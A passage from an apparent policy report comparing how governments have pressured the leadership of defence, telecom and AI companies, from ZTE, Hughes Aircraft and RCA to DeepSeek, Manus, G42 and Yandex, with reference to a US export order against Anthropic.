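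Intel's bargain would probably work only with a developer that is short of money. Anthropic is not, and it kept Dario Amodei as chief executive through both of its disputes with the government, although a co-founder took over much of the negotiating. A fall in its share price would hurt its founders and staff, but not the trustees who elect most of the directors. OpenAI is not yet publicly listed, so its board doesn't face pressure from a share price that can drop within hours.

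Influence from secret information carries over much better. Foreign spies have good reason to target every leading developer, and no board can investigate such spying as an intelligence agency can. If officials told OpenAI's directors that a candidate for chief executive had worrying contacts abroad, the directors would probably choose someone else, even without seeing the evidence.

A threat to prosecute a company's leader personally also works regardless of who holds the shareholder votes. Musk's control of SpaceX would not protect him from an indictment. A threat like the one Trump described could therefore change what a controlling founder does, although the founder would keep the job.

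The Nvidia case matters most for a board that wants to remove a leader whom the government likes. In 2023 staff and investors reversed OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman without the president's help. If directors tried to dismiss a chief executive again over a safety dispute, they might also have to resist pressure from White House officials, who could tell them that the chief executive was essential to national security and that the evidence was classified.

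## What happened when governments intervened in the leadership of defence and telecom firms?

Governments pressured the leaders of technology companies long before frontier AI existed. Defence and telecom firms are the closest comparisons, because officials thought their technology was vital to national security and often bought it, licensed it or guaranteed the loans that funded it.

At ZTE, Hughes Aircraft and KT, officials objected to the people in charge or to how the company chose them, and those people lost their positions or their power. The US Navy helped shape the rules on who could lead the newly formed RCA. The top executives of Lockheed and Qwest also left, but the evidence that the government pushed them out is weak.

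### ZTE replaced its leaders to get American parts

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, could not build its products without American chips and software. In March 2017 it settled charges that it had illegally supplied networks to Iran, paying $892 million and accepting a suspended ban on buying American goods. It also told the US Commerce Department that it was disciplining the employees responsible. In April 2018 Commerce found that ZTE had instead paid many of them full bonuses, and imposed the ban for seven years. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

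The Commerce Department set out its demands in an order signed on 8 June. ZTE had to replace the boards of two companies within 30 days and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or higher (Malay Mail, 2018). It also had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. For ten years, it would have to employ a team of compliance coordinators chosen by the department's export bureau and answerable to it (Thompson Hine, 2018).

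All 14 of ZTE's directors resigned on 29 June, and Li Zixue became chairman, according to Lightwave's *ZTE names new board per Commerce Department agreement* (2018). By 5 July ZTE had a new chief executive, Xu Ziyang, a former regional manager in Europe (SiliconANGLE's *ZTE replaces entire executive team to comply with technology ban deal* (2018)). The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it. ZTE made a heavy loss that year and returned to profit in 2019.

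Commerce had no legal authority to dismiss the directors of a Chinese company, but it controlled ZTE's access to American parts and made new leadership a condition of restoring that access. It did not choose the new leaders, and Xu came from inside the company. The order applied to people by rank, so an executive could lose their job without having been involved in the sales to Iran.

It is less clear that the change of leaders persuaded Washington to let ZTE survive. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, said President Trump had agreed to lift the ban as a personal favour to China's president, the Malay Mail reported.

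### The Air Force and Howard Hughes

Howard Hughes, the film producer and aviator, owned Hughes Aircraft through a drilling-equipment company he had inherited. Hughes Aircraft made guided missiles and fire control systems, which aimed and fired a fighter plane's weapons. Its military sales grew from $8.6 million in 1949 to $197 million in 1953, according to Ghost Metropolis' *Ramo-Wooldridge, Systems Engineering, and the Information Age*. Simon Ramo, who co-led the company's scientists with Dean Wooldridge, told an interviewer for NASA (1999) that the company had "a sort of monopoly" on the missiles and radars that defended the United States against Soviet bombers.

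Hughes often disappeared for long periods and then interfered in trivial matters. Invention & Technology's *Howard Hughes* recounts that while a senior manager was waiting for an important decision, Hughes demanded a detailed account of candy bar sales from the company's vending machines. He also refused to be fingerprinted, so he never got clearance to learn about Ramo's most secret work.

Ramo and Wooldridge resigned in August or September 1953 (accounts differ), and many other senior people left too. Harold Talbott, the Air Force secretary, flew to California but could not stop the departures (Aviation Week, 1953).

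Historians disagree about what Talbott demanded. According to UNLV Special Collections and Archives' *Hughes Aircraft and Electronics*, he told Hughes to give up any personal role in managing the company or lose all its Air Force contracts. In Invention & Technology's milder version, he told Hughes to "shape up". Time's *Electronic Chicks*, published about two years after the walkout, reported that the Air Force had first tried to get Hughes to sell the company. The UNLV archive has notes, apparently by Hughes, claiming that Talbott was the only person in the Air Force with a complaint about the plant. These accounts make it fairly certain that Talbott wanted the company run differently, but the ultimatum comes from later retellings.

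Hughes had reason to take a threat seriously. Earlier in 1953 Talbott had cancelled orders for military transport planes from the industrialist Henry Kaiser, who laid off 9,000 of his 12,200 workers the next day, according to Time. Cancelling Hughes's contracts would have hurt the Air Force too, because it had no other good source of fire control systems. But Hughes's bargaining position depended on scientists who were now leaving, and without them he might not have been able to deliver what the Air Force had ordered.

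Hughes handed major decisions to an executive board, and in 1954 Lawrence Hyland, from the electronics firm Bendix, became general manager. Time reported that by 1955 the company employed more than 20,000 people and had orders worth $313 million. Ken Richardson, a later president, said things really got going after the Pentagon forced Hughes out (Olney, in *Recollections of Hughes Aircraft, Innovative American Company*).

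Hughes kept control of the company, however. In December 1953 he transferred it to a new charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and made himself the only trustee. The UNLV archive presents the transfer as a response to Talbott's ultimatum, while the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission suggests that Hughes probably set up the charity to reduce his taxes. The institute sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for $5.2 billion in 1985, nine years after Hughes died.

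Talbott could not take Hughes Aircraft away from its owner, but the Air Force could and did give its next big project to the scientists who had left. Two of them, Ramo and Wooldridge, had started a firm to make commercial computers and semiconductors. Ramo recalled that within the firm's first week, the Air Force secretary called them in to hear secret intelligence about Soviet missiles. The government then asked them to drop their other plans and help it decide whether to build an intercontinental missile.

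### KT lost two candidates for chief executive

KT, South Korea's largest telecoms company, belonged to the state until 2002. It has no controlling shareholder. In 2022 its largest investor was the National Pension Service, a state-run fund with about a tenth of the shares.

That November Ku Hyeon-mo, KT's chief executive since 2020, said he wanted a second term. After an advisory committee found him qualified, he asked the board to consider other candidates too. On 28 December the board chose him without naming the other candidates, according to KED Global.

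The pension fund said it objected to the process. Its new investment chief said companies like KT needed an "unbiased, transparent and reasonable process" for choosing a chief executive (Daum's *NPS opposes KT's sole pick of incumbent CEO for top job*). President Yoon Suk Yeol also criticised the choice. In February 2023 the board cancelled it and announced an open competition. Ku withdrew on 23 February. Lim linked Ku's withdrawal to outside pressure and a prosecutors' investigation (*KT CEO Koo Hyun-mo, the Background Behind His Sudden Decision to Decline*).

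After an open competition, the board chose Yoon Kyoung-lim, a KT executive, but KED Global reported that ruling-party politicians called him "Ku Hyeon-mo's avatar". Prosecutors were also investigating him. He withdrew in March after the pension fund and Hyundai Motor Group, the second-largest shareholder, objected (Jeong). KT had already changed its selection process by then, so at least some of its critics probably cared more about who won than about the process.

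Three outside directors then dropped their bids for new terms, and KT expected to need about five months to form a new board, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *KT's three outside directors withdraw bid to seek extension ahead of AGM*. Park Jong-wook, an executive, ran the company in the meantime. In August, after taking eight months to find a chief executive its critics would accept, KT appointed Kim Young-shub, who had led the IT company LG CNS.

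Shareholders never voted on Ku or Yoon Kyoung-lim. The pension fund had a tenth of the votes, too few to defeat either of them alone, but by objecting it let other investors know how a state institution would vote. The president and the prosecutors added to the pressure.

Jeong noted that every KT chief executive had run into difficulty when the government changed. Kang reported in *Goo Hyun-mo Finally Falls... The Continuing Ordeal of KT CEOs* that only one of the five people who had led the company since 2002 had completed a second term. Kim said in late 2025 that he would not seek a second term, after hackers exploited KT's network to steal from its customers.

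### RCA and the admiral at its board meetings

The US Navy influenced the leadership of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) before the company existed. After the First World War, the British company Marconi dominated international radio. It offered General Electric (GE) about $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, and wanted exclusive use of the technology. Navy officers feared that Britain would control America's radio links as well as most undersea cables.

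According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), Navy Commander Stanford Hooper then asked GE to delay the sale. On 4 April 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, asked GE to "confer with representatives of the department" before it reached a final agreement. At meetings in New York on 7 and 8 April, Hooper and Admiral William Bullard appealed to the directors' patriotism, and the directors voted to end the talks with Marconi.

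In his letter, Roosevelt asked only for a meeting. GE's Owen Young later said Bullard had privately told him that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Nobody examined Wilson's role closely until 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had both died.

GE had spent more than $1 million on a machine that now had no buyer. The Navy officers suggested that GE start its own radio company and offered to help it get a legal monopoly. They drafted an agreement under which a senior naval officer would attend board meetings. The Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted to consult Congress and the cabinet before creating a monopoly, so GE went ahead without the agreement. It bought the shares that British Marconi held in its American subsidiary. The British directors sold reluctantly, partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American radio stations.

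GE set up RCA in October 1919, six months after the New York meetings. RCA's charter let only American citizens become directors or officers and limited foreigners to 20% of the votes. It also allowed the board to give the government a part in running the company. The board invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, but did not mention giving the officer a vote. In January 1920 Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings.

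These arrangements kept out foreign leaders but gave the Navy little control over the American ones. Young became chairman, and Edward Nally, who had run American Marconi, became president. Hooper had suggested that RCA keep American Marconi's staff, but by December 1920 he was complaining that several people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. RCA would not sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who didn't use its equipment or maintenance service. Young asked Hooper to be patient. RCA's board did not relax the policy until April 1922, although Bullard had been attending its meetings for two years.

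Divisions within the government made it easier for RCA to ignore the Navy. In 1921 Young wrote that several departments were trying to deal with radio, often with conflicting policies. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that the Federal Trade Commission later found that RCA had a virtual monopoly in the radio industry. According to Merrill's *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*, an antitrust case that began in 1930 forced GE to sell its stake in RCA, but GE bought the company in 1986.

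### Lockheed's executives and the loan board

In 1971 Congress gave officials explicit power over the management of Lockheed, an aircraft maker in serious financial trouble. Rolls-Royce had gone bankrupt while developing the engines for Lockheed's new airliner. The Emergency Loan Guarantee Act let a board of three senior officials guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans. If the board found that a company could not borrow because of imprudent management, it had to require management changes before guaranteeing a loan.

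The loan board evidently did not use this power against Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, who kept his job. He would have been hard to replace during the crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Lockheed Chairman Daniel Haughton, 75, Dies* credits him with arranging the credit package and persuading the British government to take over Rolls-Royce.

In 1975 Lockheed admitted to $22 million in payoffs abroad, without naming the countries or recipients. Its directors still planned for Haughton to retire when he turned 65 in September 1976 and then stay on as a consultant, according to The New York Times (1976). But in early February 1976 a Senate subcommittee published details of the payments, including some meant for officials in Japan and Europe. Haughton and Lockheed's president, Carl Kotchian, resigned at a special board meeting on 13 February.

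Time reported that some directors had complained that they didn't know how bad the revelations might be. In their letter to employees, Haughton and Kotchian wrote of "cascading waves of criticism and outright attack". Haughton retired about seven months earlier than planned because of the scandal. Robert Haack, a Lockheed director who had once run the New York Stock Exchange, became chairman.

The loan board had influence over Lockheed because the government was guaranteeing $195 million of the company's debt. A White House memo, *Current Assessment of Lockheed's Financial Situation* (Porter, 1976), shows that the board received new financial projections from Lockheed in the week of the resignations. But officials are not known to have asked either man to leave. The Senate's disclosures and the directors' anger are enough to explain the timing, although the directors must also have worried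 about keeping their lenders' support.

Lockheed survived, and in October 1977 it agreed new credit with its 24 banks that ended the need for the federal loan guarantee, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*. The government made about $30 million from fees and interest, after expenses (GAO).

The subcommittee had no power to dismiss Haughton or Kotchian, but it could publish documents that the directors could not defend. Congress could also publish such documents about the leader of an AI developer, regardless of who holds the shareholder votes.

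### Qwest and Joseph Nacchio's claim

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the American phone company Qwest, claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA) punished the company for refusing to help it spy. On 27 February 2001 he went to the NSA's headquarters to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. He said that officials also asked Qwest to join another programme, that he refused because he believed it was illegal, and that Qwest then lost government work.

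Nacchio probably raised a legal objection. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business and attended the meeting, recalled Nacchio saying that Qwest could not do something its general counsel had advised against, according to *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*.

There is less evidence that the NSA retaliated. Prosecutors pointed out that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the consortium that won Groundbreaker in July 2001. Emptywheel's blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) objected that prosecutors had written this rebuttal before Nacchio made some of the claims it was supposed to refute. Being a supplier also doesn't show that Qwest got as much work as Nacchio had expected.

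Nacchio stood trial for insider trading in 2007, accused of selling $52 million of Qwest shares in April and May 2001 while knowing that the company was in trouble. He said he had been optimistic because he expected valuable government contracts, according to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. The judge would not let him argue that the NSA had retaliated, so no jury considered that claim. The jury convicted him on 19 counts, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison (Infowarrior's *Documents*).

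Nacchio remained chief executive for almost 16 months after the NSA meeting. He left in June 2002, during an investigation into Qwest's accounts, and Richard Notebaert, a former head of the phone company Ameritech, replaced him. The SEC later alleged that Qwest had fraudulently reported about $3 billion of revenue under Nacchio. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* doubted that the $200 million contract he said Qwest had lost was large enough to matter much. Qwest recovered under Notebaert and remained independent until another phone company, CenturyLink, bought it in 2011.

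In Nacchio's account, the NSA wanted Qwest's cooperation, and he did not say that it asked for a new chief executive. Other executives who believed him might still conclude from his prosecution that refusing an intelligence agency is dangerous for anyone with something to hide.

### Comparing the six companies

| Company | Demand about leaders | Reliance on the government | Scandal | Formal power over leaders | Outcome |
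|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Replace two boards and all top executives | Could not operate without American parts | Illegal exports and false statements | None | New board and chief executive within a month of the order |
| Hughes Aircraft, 1953 | Hughes must stop managing the company, in some accounts | Sold mainly to the military | None, but its top scientists left | None | Executive board took over; Hyland arrived in 1954 |
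| KT, 2022–23 | A fairer way to choose the chief executive | Sold mostly to the public | Prosecutors were investigating both candidates | About a tenth of shareholder votes | Both candidates withdrew; Kim took over after eight months |
| RCA, 1919 | American control and a naval officer at board meetings | Wanted the Navy's help to get a monopoly | None | None | Citizenship rule adopted within six months; Bullard joined meetings three months later |
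| Lockheed, 1971–76 | None known | $195 million in guaranteed loans | Bribery | The loan board could require changes before a guarantee | Haughton and Kotchian resigned within two weeks of the Senate's disclosures; Haack took over |
| Qwest, 2001–02 | None known | Some secret contracts | Accounting fraud and insider trading | None | Nacchio left after 16 months; Notebaert took over |

A company's reliance on the government explains the results better than any other factor in the table. ZTE could not operate without American supplies, and Hughes Aircraft had few customers outside the military, so their leaders or owners had little choice but to give way. KT is the exception, since most of its revenue came from ordinary customers. The state's influence over KT came from its shares in the company, its prosecutors and the lack of a controlling owner who could protect the chief executive.

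Formal power over leaders mattered surprisingly little. The government board overseeing Lockheed's loan guarantees had the clearest power, but apparently didn't use it against the top executives. The US Commerce Department had no such power over ZTE, yet got its whole leadership replaced. At KT, the pension fund's votes mattered mostly as a threat.

A scandal made it easier to remove a leader. At Lockheed, the scandal may have been enough without any demand from the government. Talbott succeeded at Hughes Aircraft without a scandal, but he had help from people inside the company, whose departure showed that Howard Hughes was putting its work at risk. Lockheed's directors also lost confidence in their executives. Officials seem to have the most success when people inside a company already want a change.

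Having a successor ready affected how smoothly a leadership change went more than whether it happened. ZTE promoted Xu within a week of replacing its board, and Haack took over at Lockheed immediately. KT had no acceptable successor, so a temporary leader ran it for months. Haughton, who kept his job in 1971, may be the only leader protected by the lack of an obvious replacement.

Six cases cannot show how often government pressure works. Historians and reporters tend to write about companies whose leaders were forced out, and there may be no record of an official complaining privately and a board ignoring it. Other cases could suggest different causes. At Alcatel-Lucent, Sprint and Comsat, for instance, the government approved or appointed directors without any scandal.

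The six cases also can't show what would have happened without government intervention. Nacchio would probably have lost his job over Qwest's accounts anyway. Hughes Aircraft did well after 1953, but it also had a near-monopoly during the Cold War. ZTE recovered after it could buy American parts again. Better leaders may have helped both companies, but these results don't prove it.

### How AI developers differ

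Most leading AI developers depend far less on government customers than Hughes Aircraft did, and Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract. To influence who leads one of these developers, officials would need to threaten its whole business, as they did with ZTE. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic came closer, but it left the company's other models on sale.

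AI researchers can change employers as easily as Hughes's scientists did, but they need much more money to start a company. Ramo and Wooldridge began in a barber shop, while a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Discontented researchers are therefore more likely to join a rival or find rich investors. A government could help them with contracts or computing power, much as the Air Force gave Ramo and Wooldridge its missile work. Staff can also protect a leader, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so an official can use a walkout against a chief executive only if the staff side with the official.

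Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is the closest to Hughes's. He too controls a company that the military would struggle to replace and that does classified work he cannot fully see. Hughes gave up managing his company but kept control of it, and Musk could make a similar bargain over SpaceX's military business or xAI. But SpaceX also earns a lot from Starlink, its consumer internet service, so Musk could hold out longer than Hughes. A walkout also helped Talbott, whose case would have been much weaker if Ramo and Wooldridge had been happy.

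Unlike Hughes, OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a single owner, but they also lack KT's main weakness, which was that its directors needed shareholders to approve their choice of chief executive. An objection from one large investor could therefore unsettle the others. At OpenAI and Anthropic, ordinary shareholders don't elect most of the directors, so a state pension fund that bought a tenth of either company could object as loudly as South Korea's did but would have far less influence over who became chief executive.

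## How do China and other states influence who leads their AI developers?

The Chinese Communist Party chooses the heads of the country's biggest state-owned companies, but most of China's leading AI developers are private, and the party doesn't formally choose their heads. Founders still run DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, and no Chinese law gives officials a general power to replace them. Officials instead have five main ways to influence who leads these companies, mostly by disciplining leaders who already hold the job.

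| Lever | Does it select leaders? | Does it discipline them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisations | In state-owned companies, but not formally in private ones | Weakly, by watching managers | Published law and party rules |
| Small state stakes | At ByteDance, one director of a subsidiary | Yes, with a regulator behind the director | Company records |
| Regulatory campaigns | No | Very strongly | Public orders and fines |
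| State finance | Not so far at DeepSeek | Possibly, if the company needs more money | Company records and anonymous reports |
| Travel limits | No | Strongly, and in person | A published regulation, but mostly anonymous reports about AI companies |

### Party organisations and a 1% stake

Chinese Communist Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law obliges the company to support the branch's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee debates major decisions before the managers take them. A branch in a private company has a smaller role. It promotes party policy, monitors whether the company obeys the law and organises party members on the staff, but it has no legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

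A party branch has more influence when its officers are also managers. Sayari (2026), a firm that sells data on company ownership, names Zhang Fuping as both secretary of ByteDance's party committee and the company's editor-in-chief. Holding both posts gave a party officer a senior role in deciding what users could see, but that doesn't show whether the party or ByteDance picked him.

In April 2021 the state also got a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, when a company owned by three state entities bought 1% of it. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The subsidiary held some of the licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, according to Yang and Goh (2021). The stake cost 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government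 builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. It let the state appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang (BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021)).

The *Financial Times* later reported that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu a vote on its top executives and the right to name its chief editor. If so, the stake gives the state a small formal role in selecting the subsidiary's managers. That role doesn't extend to ByteDance's chief executive, because the board of the Cayman Islands parent company chooses who holds that job. Three weeks after the purchase, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced that a co-founder, Liang Rubo, would replace him as chief executive. Zhang said he was not a natural manager, and no public evidence connects his decision to the stake.

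Wu's two fellow directors can outvote him, but they have good reason not to, because the regulator behind him can fine ByteDance, order app stores to remove its products and hold up the public release of a chatbot.

### What happened to Jack Ma

Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba, the e-commerce company that now develops the Qwen models, and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group. In October 2020 he gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him nine days later. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion.

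Ma stayed out of public view until January 2021. That April regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Ant had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 it announced changes that would cut Ma's share of the votes from just over half to about 6%.

Regulators had serious reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But they had known this for years, so the timing suggests that the speech mattered. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed officials, reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the share sale.

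The campaign took away Ma's control of Ant without installing a successor chosen by the state. It did not remove a sitting chief executive of Alibaba, because Ma had retired as its chairman in 2019 and held no executive post there. It also gave other founders a reason to keep quiet. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. By then Ma had regained his public standing, but he had not recovered his votes at Ant.

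### State money without votes at DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to an unnamed source in Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Another source said the investment would let him keep steering the company. Many people had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round instead.

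By the end of October, DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State-backed investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in June, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state-backed investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, state-owned phone companies whose heads the party appoints.

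Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, explains that all 31 investors in the second round invested through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and that they have no voting rights. If the state-backed investors supplied 27% of the money, they own roughly 4.7% of the company through the partnership. In the first round, only the national AI fund invested outside this kind of arrangement, and its 980 million yuan would have bought about 0.25% of the company.

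State finance has not given officials a say in who runs DeepSeek. It could matter more if Liang needed another funding round and private investors had lost interest. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. Zheng reports that it has also hired CITIC Securities, a state-backed investment bank and one of its investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. A listing would need regulators' approval, which is the stage at which officials stopped Ant.

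### Who may leave the country

In March 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported, citing three unnamed people, that DeepSeek's executives had barred some researchers from traveling abroad freely. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether DeepSeek or the authorities had imposed the travel limits.

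The travel limits have since spread, according to press reports. In May 2026, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said top researchers at other private AI companies also had to hand their passports to their employers (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). That September, the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor reported that start-up founders and company managers needed Beijing's permission even for short private trips, and that the rule now covered their spouses and children (*Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*).

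A regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 gives Chinese officials a clearer legal basis for formal exit bans. Article 4 lets ministries stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers.

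Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the regulation, conclude that officials cannot ban someone merely because of their job or employer. But a technology ban has no fixed length, while bans for document fraud or for crimes abroad last between six months and three years. Officials must normally give the reasons for a ban in writing and say how to challenge it. They may tell the person nothing if disclosure could affect national security, an exception that could easily cover an AI founder.

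Song and Guan, writing about public officials, also point out that an employer keeping someone's passport is legally different from an exit ban. The difference matters for private laboratories too, because an engineer whose employer keeps their passport has no ministry decision to challenge.

### The founders of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and originally built it on other companies' models. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for about $2 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese officials opened a review because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

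In March 2026, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. This account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The two men, who were based in Singapore, could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta maintained that its deal with Manus was lawful.

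The order that followed in April is public. According to the law firm O'Melveny, it was a single sentence requiring the parties to unwind the sale, without explanation. It referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, which the firm took as a sign that moving a company's headquarters abroad would not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

In August the *Financial Times* reported, again citing unnamed sources, that China planned to lift the travel ban. Xiao had told his staff that he would soon return to Singapore, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. It is unclear whether or when the ban formally ended. Manus became independent again on 1 September, after Tencent and other earlier shareholders reportedly bought it back for $2 billion. Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, returned to the top jobs (Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026)).

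China left the founders, Xiao and Ji, in charge of Manus but stopped them from selling it to an American company. Barring them from leaving the country probably helped, since they could not wait out the dispute in Singapore. An investment review like the American one can block a sale, but it does not normally stop the seller's chief executive from leaving the country.

### Are China's founder-led laboratories state-directed?

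There is a good case that the Chinese state influences the people who lead its AI developers. Officials have reportedly decided who may meet DeepSeek's leaders and which founders may go abroad, and they publicly undid the sale of Manus. State-backed investors supplied a much larger share of DeepSeek's funding in October than in June. Chinese law also requires chatbots to follow censorship rules and companies to assist the intelligence services. After what happened to Ma, a founder may do what officials want before they ask.

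The opposing case is that the companies' own leaders make the decisions. Liang funded DeepSeek's early research through his own hedge fund and has kept outside investors from gaining real voting power. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent, according to one of Jiang's sources. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of guarding everything it knows, although officials may like the influence this gives China abroad. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen or dismissed the head of a leading private laboratory.

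An August 2025 report in the *Financial Times* supports both sides. Citing unnamed people, the newspaper said that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. DeepSeek tried, had technical problems and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. Officials evidently felt free to press the company on a central research decision, but they did not insist once the attempt was failing.

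China's handling of foreign sales and travel can fairly be called "state-directed", since officials set the rules and founders have little choice. For research plans and appointments, the evidence fits founders who make their own decisions within limits set by the state. It is much harder to tell how Liang would respond if officials told him to keep a model's weights secret. No such dispute has become public, which could mean that officials left him alone or that he gave way quietly.

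### G42 and its chairman

In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and has developed Arabic-language models called Jais. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, therefore answers to Tahnoun, who can directly influence who leads the company without threatening its licences or contracts. Tahnoun also chairs MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

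Other governments can still put pressure on G42 despite Tahnoun's position. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, and raised concerns about Xiao's links to Chinese companies. G42 needed American chips, so it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and got rid of its Chinese investments. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American pressure changed the company's partners and added a director, but Xiao remained chief executive.

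### Yandex's emergency power

Yandex, Russia's best-known search company, also develops AI models. In 2019, when its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York, a Russian lawmaker proposed capping foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20%. Yandex's shares fell sharply. That November, it announced a compromise: it would create a Public Interest Foundation with an 11-member board, mostly from Russian universities and business or educational bodies. The lawmaker then withdrew his bill.

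Yandex created a private foundation to satisfy the Russian government. The foundation could nominate two of the parent company's 12 directors and block anyone from building up a stake of 10% or more. Its designated directors could veto certain transfers of technology and Russian users' data. In defined emergencies, the foundation could also temporarily replace the general director of Yandex's main Russian subsidiary, an unusually explicit power over a technology company's leader.

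The foundation is not known to have used its formal power to replace the company's leader. Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in June 2022 because the European Union had imposed sanctions on him after Russia invaded Ukraine. Later that year Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, joined Yandex as an adviser, reportedly after discussing the company's future with President Vladimir Putin. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors.

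### How American practice compares

The six tests used earlier in this report show how much these arrangements differ from the US export order against Anthropic.

| Test | Exit ban on Manus's founders | G42's chairman | Yandex's foundation | US export order on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Exit law with broad security grounds | His post as chairman | Company rules | Export regulations, applied in a new way |
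| Who can use it | Central government departments | A security official | The foundation's board | The Commerce Department |
| Speed | Immediate | As fast as the board can meet | Fast, but only in a defined emergency | Immediate |
| Cost to the company | Its chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China | Possible loss of state support | Temporary loss of its chosen manager | Two models offline, one of them for 18 days |
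| Court review | Possible on paper, with little prospect of success | Unlikely | Untested | Possible, but no court ruled in time |
| Reversibility | Officials can lift the ban | The board can reappoint someone | Temporary by design | Commerce lifted it |

American officials acted against Anthropic about as quickly as Chinese officials acted against Manus, and no judge stopped either government in time. The main difference is that Manus's leaders, Xiao and Ji, had much less room to resist than Dario Amodei, who could travel, criticise the order publicly and hire lawyers to fight it. Anthropic had also already won an injunction in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, while Xiao and Ji would have had to sue in courts that answer to the same party as the planning agency.

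Exit bans also work on a founder who controls every vote, so Liang's control of DeepSeek would not let him leave China if a ministry objected. American officials have a narrower version of this power. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's secret staff abroad. The Court relied on the serious damage he was doing to national security. A chief executive who only wanted to sell an AI company to a foreign buyer would be a very different case, and the government would normally use its investment and export laws to stop the sale.

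## How might these levers be used in an AI race?

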